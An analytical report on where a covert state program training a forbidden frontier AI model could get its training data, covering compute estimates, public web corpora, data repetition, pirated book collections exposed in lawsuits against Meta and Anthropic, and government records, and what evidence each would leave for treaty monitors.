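# Sourcing training data for a secret frontier AI model

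## The question and what a frontier model is trained on

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers build one from compute (specialized chips and the electricity to run them), algorithms, and training data, which is the text, code and worked examples the model learns from. Some researchers expect later generations of these models to be dangerous, so they want states to sign an agreement, such as a treaty, that limits the training of frontier models. But a state might sign and then run a secret program, which is an effort to train a forbidden model without the other parties knowing.

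The monitors trying to catch the cheat may be inspectors, other states' intelligence services or an international body. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods they could use. Monitors can use satellites to look for the heat of undeclared data centers, and can study electricity use, customs records and large payments for hardware. Insiders can report violations. Inspectors can visit data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and chips can report their location or unauthorized use.

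*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published on July 9, 2026, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends such an agreement between the United States and China and presents it as a detailed year-by-year scenario. The two governments strike the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group would otherwise expect superintelligence in 2030. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a sympathetic summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the deal works. The two states take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side may audit. Each state assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

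All of this focuses on chips, for good reason. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips are physical objects, so states can place verifiable controls on compute more easily than on data or algorithms.

Data could still matter. It could limit what a secret program gets out of its chips, since more computation on poor or scarce data brings smaller gains. Gathering it could also reveal the program. A program has to download, buy, commission or generate its data, and this often involves a website operator, vendor, contractor or foreign AI company that may notice.

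### How much compute analysts assume

Whether data is the binding limit depends on how many chips the program has, usually measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). In the branch of the *AI 2040* scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world total goes to AI research and development, so the project has about 0.5% as much computing power as everyone else uses for that purpose.

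A reader quotes the central estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions that appeared a day after the scenario. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal and facing competent American enforcement, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply on the project's behalf adds that this number does not account for later detection. If the world total is 200 million, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, so the scenario's figure of 500,000 is toward the lower end. Astral Codex Ten says 98.5 percent of chips are traced and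 1.5 percent are missing, but it applies these percentages both to all existing chips and to China's alone, so they are not directly comparable to the supplement's range.

These numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Anyone who thinks chip tracing would work less well than this should expect a larger program that needs more data.

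Half a million H100-equivalents is a small share of the world's chips but a great deal of compute. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so together they would perform about 5 × 10^20. Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. The hidden chips could do that in under six hours at full speed, or in about 17 hours at a more realistic third of full speed. Scattered, concealed clusters would be slower, and frontier training runs have grown a lot since 2024. Even so, the program could complete the final training run of a 2024 frontier model many times over.

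A secret program's main shortage is compute for research, the long series of experiments needed to develop a better model. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute slows an AI-driven acceleration of progress about sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project's calculations imply that a secret program would need somewhat more than a decade before it could reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve their successors. Those calculations cover chips and don't address whether a program with enough chips for a training run would also have enough training data.

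### What each stage of training uses

Leading companies publish little about their training data, so complete counts are rare. But the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory, released its Olmo 3 models with their training data and described both in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). The largest model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and falls well short of the frontier. The report's figures are therefore a better guide to the proportions of different kinds of data than to the amount a frontier model would need.

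Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one percent. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

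Ai2 pretrained on up to about 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with smaller amounts of code and academic writing. That is about 4.4 trillion words, or 44 million books of 100,000 words. It then added about 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering. Larger models are trained on more tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for its December 2024 model, DeepSeek-V3. The number a secret program would need depends on its compute.

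Post-training covers the later stages, which turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant or agent and use smaller and more carefully chosen data.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to produce that answer. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but on different text. For a reasoning model, each answer begins with a reasoning trace, the written step-by-step working that leads to the final answer. Ai2 used somewhat more than two million examples for its reasoning model. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total about 20 billion tokens, or about a third of one percent of the pretraining corpus. People or other models have to write these answers. Ai2 took most of its reasoning traces from existing models, so those traces are synthetic data, meaning training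 data written by a model instead of a person.

The model next learns from preference labels, each a person's judgement that one model answer is better than another. In the older method, developers train a separate model on these labels to predict which answer people would favor, then train the main model to score well with that predictor. Ai2 instead used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate predictor. It used roughly 200,000 pairs of answers. For its reasoning models, Ai2 mostly replaced human judges by pairing answers from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one and treating the stronger model's answer as the preferred one.

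The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained in environments. A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic checker, a program that scores answers without a human, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match test for a mathematical result. The model attempts each task several times, the checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in successful attempts more probable. Ai2 used roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage, across mathematics, coding, instruction following and open conversation. No program can verify that a conversation is good, so another model graded the conversations.

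The prompts take up very little space, because the model writes nearly all the text in this stage, and the amount it can write depends on compute. Good tasks are scarce, because they must be hard enough to teach the model something and have a checker it cannot fool. Exercises with one right answer are easy to write, but it takes much more work to build a task that keeps an agent busy for hours in a realistic software system. Frontier companies train their models for such work, so they probably need many more and far more elaborate environments than Ai2 did.

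Over the course of training, the quantity of collected material falls from trillions of tokens to a hundred thousand tasks, while the skill that goes into each item rises. A secret program would first have to copy, filter and store bulk text, and later find capable people or models to make good tasks and labels.

### What the verification reports make of data

The main reports on verification barely cover data. Wasil and colleagues note that an agreement might stipulate which types of training data a run may use, but none of their ten methods targets data acquisition. Inspections of AI developers come closest, because they could include audits of documents and training transcripts. Insiders could also report on data, as on anything else.

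Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organize their review around three goals: locating AI compute, verifying that known compute is not running a large training run, and verifying that evaluations of a model are authentic. These goals concern chips and finished models. The long table of contents in Harack and colleagues lists sections on personnel, hardware, electrical infrastructure and secure enclosures, and an appendix on verifying algorithms, but no section on training data. The nearest heading, "Data-centric distillation", is in an appendix on the difficulties of evaluating models. The AI Futures Project names four priorities for further research on covert projects. Only one involves data, and it is to find better ways to bound how much capability a program could gain through distillation, which means training one model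 (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

The emphasis on chips is defensible. A chip can be in only one place at a time, while a file can be copied any number of times without removing the original. Rules about which data a run may use also assume that someone has declared the run, which a secret program would not do. This argument fits public web text well, but it fits badly where the data does not exist until a program pays specialists to produce it, or where the data is behind the access controls of a foreign company with its own reasons to watch for misuse.

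### Catching up and passing

A secret program may want to match the best foreign model or surpass it, and the two aims call for different data.

A program that is catching up can use distillation because it has a stronger model to learn from. The teacher may be an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Otherwise the program may turn to output harvesting, collecting the outputs of another organization's model for distillation without that organization's consent. Stealing a model's parameters would go further, since the program would not need the data behind anything the stolen model can do. The AI Futures Project treats whether theft can be prevented as unsettled, and its scenario depends on states eventually agreeing on the answer.

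How much a state gains by catching up depends on the terms of the agreement. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier, and the two governments jointly raise a shared ceiling on capability. Astral Codex Ten describes the resulting models as available to everyone. A secret program that only matched the permitted models would take a large risk for very little gain, so the program to worry about is one that exceeds the ceiling. Under a simple freeze that holds each state at its current level, a lagging state would break the agreement just by catching up, and it could use its rivals' models to do so.

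Distilling the best foreign model gives a program no obvious way to surpass it, because distillation transfers only what the teacher model's outputs contain. Reinforcement learning is more promising, because an automatic checker can reward a correct answer that no teacher would have found. The program then needs tasks at the edge of what its best model can do, with checkers it can trust, and in many fields only specialists can write them. In the discussion of the scenario, the reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project notes that algorithms diffuse to covert projects while compute does not. Data falls somewhere in between, since a hidden laboratory may learn from a published method what kind of data to make but still has to make it, unless someone has released the data too.

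Catching up with a leading model is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer can surpass it. If a developer with few chips comes close to a leading model by training on its answers, this shows that the leader's data took little compute to imitate, but not how the developer would have done without a leader to imitate.

Public web text, specialist records, code, reasoning traces, human labels, harvested outputs and synthetic data differ widely in these respects, and three questions bring out the differences. How much of the material does a secret program need, given its compute and its aim? If it cannot get the best version, how good are the substitutes, and how much capability does it lose by using them? What evidence does the acquisition leave behind, and who holds it? That evidence helps monitors only if they can tell it apart from the activity of lawful developers, who under most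 agreements would still crawl websites, hire annotators and pay for access to foreign models every day.

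## Public web text: Common Crawl and FineWeb

Web pages make up most of a model's pretraining data, and a developer can get them without crawling the web. Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007, runs a crawler (a program that visits websites and saves their pages) and gives the results away. According to its own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*, it has over 300 billion pages from 19 years, and over 10,000 research papers cite them.

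Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (individually named sites) between August 7 and August 20, 2026. About 0.7 billion of the pages were at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. The crawl is 360 tebibytes (roughly 400 terabytes) uncompressed. The raw pages with their HTML take up 85 tebibytes when compressed, and a text-only version takes up less than 6.

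Anyone can copy these files from Amazon's cloud storage. In 2026 Common Crawl also put its April crawl on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, and released the first stable version of its download tool.

### From crawls to a training corpus

Raw crawls make poor training text because pages carry menus, adverts and spam, and one article can appear on dozens of sites. Most companies keep their cleaning methods secret, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face (2024) published both their method, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and the resulting corpus, FineWeb, which holds 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They tested their choices by training small models that differed only in their data and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks.

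The team first extracted text from the raw pages with an open-source tool, because Common Crawl's text-only files kept too many menus. Models trained on this text did clearly better than models trained on the text-only files.

The team then dropped sites on an adult-content blocklist, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and removed pages that failed an earlier corpus's rules on quality and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

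Deduplication was harder to get right. The team used MinHash, which cuts each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. If two pages share a fraction *s* of all the sequences that occur in either, they agree on any one number with probability *s*. Two pages count as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77 percent when *s* is 0.75 and about 5 percent when *s* is 0.5.

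Deduplicating all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them barely improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the surviving pages were worse than the removed ones, with more ads and incoherent lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, so keeping only one copy of each raises the share of junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. FineWeb uses this approach, so it still contains many near-copies of the same pages from different months.

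The last filters brought the total down to 15 trillion tokens. Some of these filters came from C4, an older public corpus. The team designed three more, which remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, where repeated lines make up much of the text, or where most lines are very short.

The team also made a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. It had an open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to predict the grades, and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens. A small model trained on a sample of them scored 37 percent on MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, compared with 33 percent for the same model trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a test of school science, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent.

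All this took little compute. The team estimates that its test models used 80,000 H100-hours, and running the educational classifier over the whole corpus took another 6,000. A program with 500,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computing in just over ten minutes, but it wouldn't need to repeat the work, because both corpora are free to download.

FineWeb covers English. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper on searching training corpora, cites a 2025 successor, FineWeb2, that adapts the pipeline to every language. Common Crawl has since added IBM's quality and topic labels to its own archive, so users can select medical or educational pages without building a classifier. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a second quality classifier for web pages and a "World Knowledge" classifier, which finds pages with rare facts in text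 that other filters rate medium or low.

### How many tokens the program could use

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a given amount of compute produces the lowest loss when D is about 20N. If N = D/20, then C = 6D²/20, so D = √(20C/6).

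If the secret program runs 500,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 30 percent of their full speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, C is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The formula then gives about 66 trillion tokens and a model with 3.3 trillion parameters. Because D grows only with the square root of compute, the AI Futures Project's range of 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden chips corresponds to 42 to 155 trillion tokens. If the 500,000-chip program spent only a tenth of its compute on the run and kept the rest for research, the formula would give 21 trillion tokens.

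The rule fits current models badly. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters (the active parameters) for any one token, and only these count toward training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and GLM-5 trained on 28.5 trillion. The table compares these models with the 2022 rule. Its last two columns are calculated from the reported numbers.

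| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | about 710 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 670 | 10²⁵ |
| Secret program under the 2022 rule | 3.3 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 66 trillion | 20 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

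These models use far more tokens per active parameter than the rule recommends. One reason is that the rule minimizes training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with few active parameters, trained on a great deal of text, takes less compute to run. This would matter even to a secret program with no paying customers, because its models would run on the same hidden chips during reinforcement learning and research.

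How many tokens the program could use therefore depends on the model design it chooses. If it kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, it would need about 380 trillion tokens to use the same compute. But it could train a larger model on less text, somewhat less efficiently.

Matching the open models takes much less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 10²⁵ operations by this formula, which the hidden chips could do in less than a day. DeepSeek judges that the model trails the leading closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. Post-training accounts for part of that result, but about 33 trillion tokens of pretraining were still enough to support near-frontier performance.

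### Whether there is enough text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, estimates the total stock of public text. Using Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web, it assumes about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion.

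Much of this text is junk. The team judged that a developer could use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, and that repeating the good text would stretch it up to fivefold. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the updated paper, puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens (90 percent interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

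The 66 trillion tokens from the 2022 rule are about a fifth of this stock, and the upper figure of 155 trillion is about half. A run at DeepSeek's ratio would need more than all of it. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest lawful training runs to exhaust public text around 2028, at roughly 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 40 times the compute assumed here. So the program would probably reach this limit later than the companies it was trying to match, and could learn how they got around it.

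A state may also have access to text that companies can't easily use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but they doubt that developers will use much of it, because privacy law restricts it, its quality is lower and it is split among rival companies. A government that can compel its domestic platforms to cooperate would find the privacy and ownership obstacles easier to overcome, but more people would then know about the project.

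### Repeating the same text

A program that runs out of new text can train on its existing text for several epochs, or full passes through the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models of up to about 9 billion parameters. One model that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Gains continued up to about 16 epochs and then faded quickly.

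The team fitted a formula for how much fresh text repeated text is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, the equivalent number of fresh tokens is U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15)). Training on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens 4.4 times uses 66 trillion tokens in total, which by this formula are worth about 60 trillion fresh ones. On this evidence, a program could cover its whole need with one public English corpus, with little loss from repetition.

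The newest experiments are less encouraging. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one, which agrees with the earlier work. But repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four to five epochs at the 2022 rule's 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Formulas like the one above can't represent this, because in them repetition never does harm.

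Chai and Xiong found that repeating text adds about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits of loss per byte, where z = (R′ − 1)N/U, R′ is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. If all of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are unique, z is about 0.74 for the secret program's 3.3-trillion-parameter model and the extra loss is about 0.015. If only the 4 trillion tokens that survived deduplication across all the snapshots count as unique, the model has to read them about 16 times, and the extra loss is about 0.31. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the worst way of ordering repeated text, replaying each block back to back, added up to 0.46.

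The true figure for FineWeb lies somewhere between these values, because two pages that are 75 percent alike still differ in a quarter of their text. Chai and Xiong's models had at most about 2 billion parameters, so applying their formula to a model over a thousand times larger is a guess. It suggests that English web text alone would not comfortably supply the largest run the program could afford. Other languages, code and books would help. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, mixing in Python code effectively doubled the number of useful tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

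Some kinds of text remain scarce no matter how much the program downloads. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and the shortage is worst for languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine.

### Copying an archive and crawling the live web

Text takes up little space. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates four bytes per token. At that rate, the 8 trillion tokens used to train SmolLM3, a small open model, take up 32 terabytes. FineWeb takes up about 60 terabytes, less than the compressed raw pages of a single monthly crawl. A corpus of 66 trillion tokens takes up about 260 terabytes and would fit on about a dozen large hard drives.

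A state can therefore copy everything it needs before an agreement begins, when doing so is legal and unremarkable. Its companies may already hold suitable corpora, as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI do. Amazon and Hugging Face may have records of who downloaded what, but thousands of researchers use the same files, so the records would give very little indication of a download's purpose. A later ban on holding such corpora would be hard to enforce, because inspectors could not rule out hidden copies.

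Crawling the live web is much easier to notice. Every request reaches someone else's server, and companies such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, can compare requests across many of them. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused Perplexity, which runs an AI-powered answer engine, of crawling under a disguised identity after websites blocked its declared crawler.

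Perplexity disputed the finding. *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, an unofficial copy of a news article, quotes its reply that its systems fetch pages only when users ask for them. Perplexity also said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with three to six million daily requests from an unrelated service that Perplexity used only occasionally. Monitors would have the same trouble attributing traffic, because they could see an unidentified crawler long before they could prove who runs it. A secret program would have stronger reasons than Perplexity to hide its crawling by using a third party.

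However, Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl fetched about 150 million pages a day, 25 to 50 times the disputed traffic. A secret program that tried to rebuild a corpus of that size from the live web would leave a great deal of evidence, and it would have no good reason to try while free archives exist.

Websites are also blocking crawlers. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and in 2025 Common Crawl warned that many sites were blocking its crawler this way without realizing it. It has also published a list of the legal opt-out requests from publishers. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default and to let websites charge them for access.

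Blocking may be shrinking the free archive. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that Common Crawl's July 2025 crawl captured 2.42 billion pages from 47.6 million hosts. The August 2026 crawl had 12 percent fewer pages and 16 percent fewer hosts. Blocking is only one possible cause, since Common Crawl also decides how much to collect, and its October 2025 crawl was larger than either, at 2.61 billion pages. If access keeps tightening, older copies will become more valuable, because a state that stored them early will have pages that later crawlers can't reach.

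### What an old corpus lacks

A corpus that a state copied in 2029 would contain nothing written later, which matters because the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret program might need more than a decade.

The loss is small in volume. If each monthly crawl adds 0.7 billion new pages of about 7,000 bytes, a year of crawls yields about 15 trillion tokens before filtering. Applying Villalobos and colleagues' range of 10 to 40 percent leaves 1.5 to 6 trillion usable tokens a year, compared with the tens of trillions in the stockpile.

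However, the missing text is more useful than its volume suggests, because it includes new scientific results and new versions of programming languages and software libraries. The GLM-5 team gained 28 percent more unique tokens of code by refreshing its copies of the main code-hosting sites and collecting more web pages containing code. A model trained only on old code would write code for outdated versions of software, which would be a handicap for a program that wanted its models to do AI research.

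One advantage of old text is that people wrote nearly all of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 36 trillion words a year, close to the researchers' estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. Most of the models' words never reach a public website, but some do, and there are more models now. Common Crawl found 584,107 llms.txt files (pages that websites publish for language models to read) in its July 2026 crawl, and a software plugin had produced two thirds of them. Repeated training on model-written text can make a model's output narrower and less realistic, so lawful developers have to filter it out.

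A secret program could fill most of the gap with a small amount of recent material. Research papers, software documentation and news from a given year take up far less space than a web crawl, and the state's lawful companies would be collecting them anyway. If one of those companies passed on a copy, foreign website operators would notice nothing unusual. Monitors would need an insider or an inspection of the company's records to detect the transfer.

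## Books and specialist records: shadow libraries and government archives

Some of the text developers most want never appears on an open web page. Books are the best-documented example, because American authors sued two companies for copying them, and the court records show how each company secretly built its collection and how this became public.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta, which develops the Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained the appeal of books as training data in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Books are long and keep a consistent style and structure, so they help a model learn to handle more text at once, and they are generally better written than text from the internet. Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had issued his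 *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### What the companies took

Both companies used shadow libraries, which are online collections that let anyone download books and journal articles regardless of copyright status. Examples include Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anna's Archive combines several such libraries.

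| Company | Collection | When | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 books |
| Anthropic | LibGen | June 2021 | at least 5 million copies |
| Anthropic | Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | at least 2 million copies |
| Meta | LibGen | October 2022 | possibly over 80 terabytes |
| Meta | Anna's Archive | early 2024 | no agreed figure |
| Anthropic | Printed books, bought and scanned | from spring 2024 | millions of books |

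Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 when the company was at most two months old. Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to take them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers mostly did not hold the AI training rights, which belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meanwhile, Meta had downloaded LibGen to test whether books would improve its models. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then confirmed that LibGen held most of the works certain publishers were offering, and stopped negotiating.

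The amount of data Meta downloaded is uncertain. *Judge: Pirate libraries may have profited from Meta torrenting 80TB of books*, a news report on the ruling, says it may have included more than 80.6 terabytes from LibGen alone. The Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers and is not neutral, says Meta took hundreds of terabytes in total. Most of the data must have been page images, formatting and duplicates, because the text of seven million books of 100,000 words each would take up only about four terabytes.

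OpenAI has also acknowledged, in a separate lawsuit, that it downloaded LibGen, and says it later deleted the files. *DeepSeek-VL* (2024), a paper by Lu, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, reports that they cleaned 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive. They turned the books into page images to teach a model that reads both images and text to read documents. The paper doesn't establish that DeepSeek's main language models trained on the same books.

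### How much books add

Alsup wrote that a developer training only on books would need millions per model, and that one using books as a small part of the mix would still need hundreds of thousands. Either amount is small next to a modern pretraining corpus. Half a million books of 100,000 words each come to about 67 billion tokens, or 0.1 percent of the 66 trillion that the secret program could use under the 2022 scaling rule. All seven million of Anthropic's pirated copies would come to just under a trillion tokens, or about 1.4 percent, and many are duplicates.

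Even a collection of every book in the world would supply only about a quarter of the corpus. In 2010 Google estimated that there were about 130 million distinct books, which would come to about 17 trillion tokens at the same average length.

Books therefore matter for their quality, which the rulings describe but do not measure. Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but Alsup accepted, on the authors' evidence, that the company could have trained its models without any. It would have had to pay staff writers to produce good examples and engineers to improve bad ones, and to spend more on electricity for extra training. A developer without books would therefore spend more, though how much more is unknown.

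### How the secrets came out

Meta listed Books3 among the training sources in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and authors sued the company that July. The public learned of Meta's LibGen downloads, and of Zuckerberg's part in the decision, only when the court unsealed documents in January 2025, about 27 months after the first download.

Anthropic kept its LibGen download out of public view for about four years. Authors sued in August 2024, which forced the company to hand over documents and answer questions. Ten months later, Judge Alsup's order listed the three pirate collections with their dates and sizes.

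By then Anthropic had changed its methods. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to a few publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought printed books in bulk, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

Anthropic also wanted to keep its book-scanning project secret, although Alsup later found it lawful. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces part of a Washington Post article on the internal planning document for Project Panama, Anthropic's name for the scheme. The document includes the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year and often bought tens of thousands of books at a time from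 used-book dealers. Booksellers and scanning contractors therefore knew that someone was buying on a huge scale, but the project became public only through the lawsuit in summer 2025.

The planning document became public later. In January 2026 the court's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) decided which filings could stay secret, and the Post drew on more than 4,000 pages from the case. Anthropic denies using the pirated books in its commercial models, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, but Alsup found that it trained some models on parts of the pirated collections.

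Fear of exposure also shaped Meta's conduct. Employees worried in internal messages that others might trace the downloads to the company, and the writer of a December 2023 email warned that press coverage could weaken its position with regulators. The downloads could be traced because Meta used torrenting, in which a downloader collects pieces of a file from many other users' computers. Those users can see who is requesting the pieces, and the downloader may also send pieces to others. Chhabria did not resolve the authors' claim that Meta had illegally distributed books by torrenting.

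### What the lawsuits cost

Judge Alsup held that training on the books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled in August 2025, avoiding a trial that could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

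Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*). It pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. That number is much lower than seven million because the list counts each work once and leaves out books without a timely US copyright registration. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works by April.

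Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals in August, two of them from law firms seeking a share of the fees, and separate suits by 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement. A *Complaint* (2026) filed in May accuses Anthropic of distributing books while it downloaded them, and also challenges its scanning of books.

### Whether a state would be exposed in the same way

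The authors exposed these companies because they could sue, had a financial reason to, and could use a court's power to demand internal records. They would have almost no such power over a secret state program. A government is generally immune from suit in foreign courts, and its own courts are unlikely to order it to open a classified project. The government also has no need to publish a paper naming its sources.

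Anthropic's book sourcing went unnoticed for four years, but that is weak evidence of how long a state could hide a program from foreign intelligence services, which look for weapons programs but not for used-book purchases. The two lawsuits also can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other companies did the same and were never caught.

The Anthropic case shows what monitors could find if they had powers like those of an American court. Anthropic had planned to store its books forever, so the copies still existed years later. It also had catalogs of titles, emails about purchases, and a spreadsheet listing which data went into which models. It handed over the spreadsheet and later took it back, which led to another dispute. If the state gave an inspector access to the right site and the inspector had a right to such records, they could learn a great deal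 in ten months.

Even then, a collection of books would be as ambiguous a piece of evidence as a copy of the web, since several lawful companies have one. A state that had not copied the shadow libraries in time could scan its own national library's holdings without alerting any bookseller or foreign website operator. The cost would not prevent this. If the program's 500,000 H100-equivalents cost $25,000 each, the chips would cost $12.5 billion, hundreds of times the tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic spent on printed books.

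### What governments do with their own records

Governments also hold records that no shadow library has, including patient notes from public hospitals, measurements from national laboratories, process data from state-owned factories and the results of weapons research. The United States and China both have publicly acknowledged programs to turn such records into training data.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy. The order directs the department to build a computing platform and train scientific models on federal datasets, which it describes as the world's largest collection of such data. The department had 120 days to choose the first datasets and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. That work included digitizing and standardizing records and documenting where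 they came from. A government has to do much of this before training even on data it already owns. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

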